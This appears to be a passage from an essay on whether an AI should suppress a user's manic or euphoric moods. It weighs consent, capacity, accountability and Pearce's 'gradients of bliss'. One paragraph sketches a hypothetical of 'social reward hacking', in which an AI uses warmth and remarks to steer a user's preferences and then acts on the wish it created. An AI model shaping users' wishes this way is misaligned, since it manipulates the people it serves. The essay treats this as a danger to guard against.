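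One compromise is to give every self some weight. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's proposal that rational choice should aggregate the values of our past, present and expected future selves. In the paper's experiments, tying an AI more tightly to historical preferences left the population worse off. This is a reason not to give the past all the weight, but it doesn't tell us how much to give. In the two-mood model, the decision flips at a weight of exactly half, so whoever sets the weights decides whether Amira gets treated.

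No formula can avoid that choice. Imagine that the table of scores describes a woman who has left a controlling religious group. As a member, she would have scored a day outside the group at −4, and now she scores it at +8. The numbers in the table are the same, but most of us would now side with the later self. Carroll and colleagues also use examples to argue that the mathematical structure of a case may not determine which changes in a person are legitimate.

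### What the clinical grounds would require of an AI

Clinicians use other information to decide which wishes to follow, and an AI could in principle use it too.

**Consequences.** The AI would need a reliable prediction for this person, not for people with her diagnosis. In the invented ledger, treatment gained 280 points if the person would otherwise be depressed and lost 200 if not. Suppose that treating her against her will takes away another 100 points in either case, through humiliation and lost trust. To expect a net gain, the AI would then have to be more than 62.5% sure that she would otherwise be depressed, up from 42%. It could probably be that sure after a first mania, but not about David Ho, who had elevated episodes for almost two decades without any depression. Even a very confident prediction would not entitle the AI to overrule a competent refusal, just as a doctor may not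 force a smoker to quit even if he would almost certainly be happier in ten years.

**Well-being.** This argument is strongest when a person's satisfaction rests on a mistake, and the obvious response is to correct the mistake. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose that an AI should not increase the factual errors behind people's preferences, and may help reduce them where the evidence is reliable. They exclude moral disagreement. The AI could tell Daniel how often new restaurants fail and what his sister stands to lose. If his joy faded as he took this in, nobody would have suppressed it. If he understood the odds and was still overjoyed, the AI would have no mistake left to correct and would need another reason to go further.

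An AI would need a standard for capacity that doesn't depend on happiness or agreement with the AI. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) discusses people whose moral judgements changed over repeated sessions, some of whom came to rely on fewer features of the cases. We might want an AI to ignore such a change if they had stopped considering all the information. But they might also have worked out which features mattered, and we can't tell which happened from a simpler pattern of choices. An assessor would have to ask them, as a psychiatrist would have to ask Daniel what could change his mind.

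The AI should not assess Amira's capacity. If its goal is her happiness and her refusal hinders that goal, it scores higher by finding that she lacks capacity. Psychiatrists can have a similar bias, which is one reason for independent doctors and tribunals.

Authenticity is an even weaker justification for an AI than for a doctor. A doctor already has trouble explaining why the wish a patient has on medication is more the patient's own than the one they have off it. An AI that has talked to Amira every day for a year has also influenced both of her wishes.

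**Earlier wishes.** Consent in advance is the most promising justification, provided that Amira had capacity when she gave it and knew she was giving it to an AI. She would have to specify which signs allow the system to act and what it may do. *Position*, which argues for AI systems that serve users' well-being, answers the charge of paternalism with user choice, transparency, reversibility and the ability to override the system. Those safeguards work for a chatbot that nags. But an override that Amira could use while manic would defeat the purpose of a self-binding arrangement, and without one she would have no way out. A reasonable solution would be to let an independent assessor release her as soon as she regains capacity, and to have the AI's authority lapse after a fortnight unless a tribunal renews it.

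Even with all this in place, the AI should try less restrictive options first. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) recommends that a system point out when a request conflicts with preferences the user has stored, and that users set and control any limits themselves. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) compares a conversational AI to a fiduciary, somebody with a duty to act in another's interests. It treats the fiduciary as an adviser and not a moral authority, and suggests considering how severe and likely a harm is and whether it falls on others. For Daniel in March, the steps might run as follows:

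1. Show him what he wrote in January about sudden business plans.
2. Hold the transfer for 72 hours, if he agreed to this when he was well.
3. Call the person he named.
4. Ask a clinician to assess his capacity and consider treatment.

The first three steps leave his mood alone and might be enough to save his sister's money. Only the fourth could end the euphoria, and the clinician would decide whether to take it. Amira's good week would justify little beyond the first step, because she has no delusion, there is no large transfer to stop, and she hasn't asked in advance for anyone to end it.

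### How an AI differs from a psychiatrist

The AI's clearest advantage is data. A psychiatrist may see Amira for half an hour every three months and rely on her memory of the rest. The AI could have years of daily records of her mood, sleep and spending, and could check whether her highs do come before her lows. It still couldn't observe how she would have felt without lithium during the years she took it. It would need to estimate that from periods off the drug, or from comparisons with other people who may not resemble her.

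Scale makes such an AI's mistakes more serious. If it looked after a million people and wrongly judged 1% of them to be unhealthily happy, it would suppress the good moods of 10,000 people, probably for the same reason. Patients who think their psychiatrist has an eccentric view of happiness can see a different psychiatrist, but a second copy of the same AI would give the same opinion. Scale could also help expose an error, since a pattern across 10,000 cases is easier to detect than one across ten, but only if somebody outside the company can examine the records.

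Accountability is also less developed for AI than for psychiatrists. A psychiatrist who wrongly treats Amira can face a tribunal, a court or the loss of a licence. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI for human flourishing, raises the question of who would be accountable to whom if such a system failed or systematically disadvantaged some groups. Until the law is clear, a named clinician should have to authorise any step that changes a person's mood against their will.

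The hardest difference to guard against is the AI's power to shape the wishes it consults. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "social reward hacking" for an AI's use of social cues to shape people's preferences and perceptions in ways that serve its short-term rewards at the expense of their well-being. The paper also cites studies in which people took advice more readily from those they felt close to. Suppose the AI spends the winter remarking on how peaceful Amira seems, and is a little warmer whenever she criticizes hypomania. By March she says that she doesn't want any more good weeks. She has capacity, her consent is on record, and nobody has lied to her, but the AI is acting on a wish it helped to create.

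Kanwal and Tran suggest limiting how far a system may move a person's preferences from a baseline, such as how they would have developed with minimal intervention. We can roughly apply this to the model by counting the days on which mood changes. For a person with 60 elevated days, treatment changes the mood on 60 days, while extending the elevation to 330 days changes it on 270. A limit of 100 days would allow the treatment and forbid the extension. It would also forbid treating somebody who was naturally elevated for 330 days, even if that person was losing money and friends. Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person's existing course is harmful, as in addiction. A simpler precaution would be to record Amira's wishes before the AI starts advising her, and to have someone else discuss any later change with her.

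### The cost of never intervening

Forbidding an AI ever to suppress a pleasure that somebody values would avoid these many errors, but it would not stop the illness from changing people's wishes without their consent or any record of the change. If the AI does not intervene, Daniel's wishes in March prevail because of a mood that he neither chose nor later endorsed.

The AI may not be able to stay out of the decision. If it handles Daniel's payments and he tells it at three in the morning to send his sister's savings to a kitchen supplier, it must either send the money or refuse. If he had asked it in January to refuse such requests, sending the money out of respect for his autonomy would disregard the only instruction he had thought about carefully.

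The harm can be extreme. Gareth John, who has bipolar disorder and replied to Pearce in an IEET essay, values the creativity and euphoria of his hypomania, but he also describes three past marriages, lost employment and ten suicide attempts. Depression probably caused much of this harm. Still, a rule protecting every high that people value would have stopped an AI from helping him, even if he had begged for that help in advance.

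People look after each other without a theory of whose wishes count. Carroll and colleagues take some encouragement from this and think AI systems might learn to make similarly acceptable trade-offs. In *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (Axios, 2026), Amanda Askell of Anthropic says that we like "people looking out for us without being paternalistic". A good friend can do this, but a friend can't alter a person's brain chemistry, and the person can cut off contact.

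### The danger of a licence to correct happiness

The opposite worry is that an AI allowed to suppress "false" happiness could suppress too much. If false means out of proportion to a person's circumstances, the category includes new love, religious joy and a man's contentment in a dull job. If it means that the person would feel differently with more information, few of us could be sure that any of our pleasures were safe from suppression.

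The same licence would let an AI that shared Pearce's low opinion of ordinary moods decide that Amira's calm months were the false ones and raise her mood regardless of her wishes. *Positive Alignment* asks who has the standing to define flourishing, and lists individuals, communities, AI companies and democratic institutions as candidates. Whoever defined it, everyone else would have to hope that the definition accepted a wide range of moods as good.

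We can accept this objection and still allow some intervention, because the best reasons for stopping Daniel don't depend on whether his happiness is false. He may be unable to weigh the risk, he is about to lose somebody else's money, and in the second version of the story he asked for help. A rule that named only these conditions would limit intervention, though a nervous company might stretch it by coming to count a husband's exhaustion as serious harm. But a court can examine whether money was at risk or someone had asked for help, whereas it would have very little evidence for judging an AI's claim that a woman's joy was not real.

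### Would a safer, lasting good mood do instead?

There may be alternatives to suppressing a high or leaving people alone. *The Hedonistic Imperative*, Pearce's manifesto on HedWeb, predicts that our descendants will learn to channel, control and diversify euphoric peaks, which medicine now only suppresses. They might combine emotional stability with the energy and optimism of a high. Pearce treats wireheading as one legitimate choice among many, and complains that people mistake it for the whole proposal.

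Pearce instead favors a life motivated by "information-sensitive gradients" of bliss, which *David Pearce*, an Effective Altruism Forum entry, contrasts with "indiscriminate maxed-out bliss". Suppose a person's mood now ranges from −6 to +7. An electrode might hold it at +10 whatever happened, whereas with gradients it might range from +3 to +9. Bad news would still feel worse than good news, and the person would still have a reason to respond to it. This would answer one of the main objections to euphoria, that it persists when circumstances call for a different feeling.

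Even a modest version would be hard to beat on lifetime pleasure. In the ledger, the untreated person who never got depressed scored 930 points in a year with 40 elevated days. A steady mood of +2.6 would score 949, so raising every ordinary day by little more than half a point would add more pleasure than the 40 elevated days did.

Something like this mood already exists. PsychEducation describes hyperthymia as a continuous mild elevation, in which people have more energy and ideas, are more sociable and need less sleep. Many are very successful. But if they become depressed, their depressions can be complicated and are more likely to get worse on antidepressants. The fact that some people have always been this way also doesn't show that a drug or a gene could safely give Amira the same mood. Pearce expects the biological roots of suffering to disappear over the next thousand years or so,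 but people choosing between lithium and hypomania today can't wait for that.

A lasting good mood would also bring back the problem of approval. People with hyperthymia see the rest of us as unreasonably pessimistic, according to Qualia Computing's *Information-Sensitive Gradients of Bliss* (2016). If an AI permanently raised Amira's mood, she would probably be delighted, but her delight would be weak evidence that she had been right to accept the change. Her judgement might also suffer. In Penguin Random House's *A Conversation with Kay Redfield Jamison*, Jamison warns that exuberance can lead to undue confidence, needless risks and neglect of other people's feelings. An AI would need Amira's informed consent before the change, and would have to give her a way to return to her old mood and reconsider.

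Whether the proposal would satisfy people who miss their highs depends on what they miss. John would give up his depressions without hesitation. He is less sure about giving up his hypomania, but would welcome control over its length, intensity and unpleasantness, which is quite close to what Pearce proposes. Amira, who liked her energy and ease with people, might be content with a milder high that never ended.

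Other people value the intensity itself. *Mania May Be a Mental Illness in Its Own Right*, in Scientific American, reports Ho's account of his first episode, at the age of 58, when he began dancing to a recording of Bach and pretending to conduct. He felt that he was creating the music, flashes of insight "rained down", and he saw beauty everywhere. A steady +2.6 would have felt very different. Lodge missed what he took to be knowledge of reality, which no improvement in his everyday mood would have supplied.

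Pearce could reply that his future includes peaks of mood as well as a higher floor. Perhaps Amira could have a fortnight of hypomania every spring, with a fixed end date and no depression afterwards. She might well agree to that in February, but on the last day of the fortnight she might feel better than she had all year and refuse to let it end. The AI would then have to decide whether to follow her earlier agreement or her new refusal.
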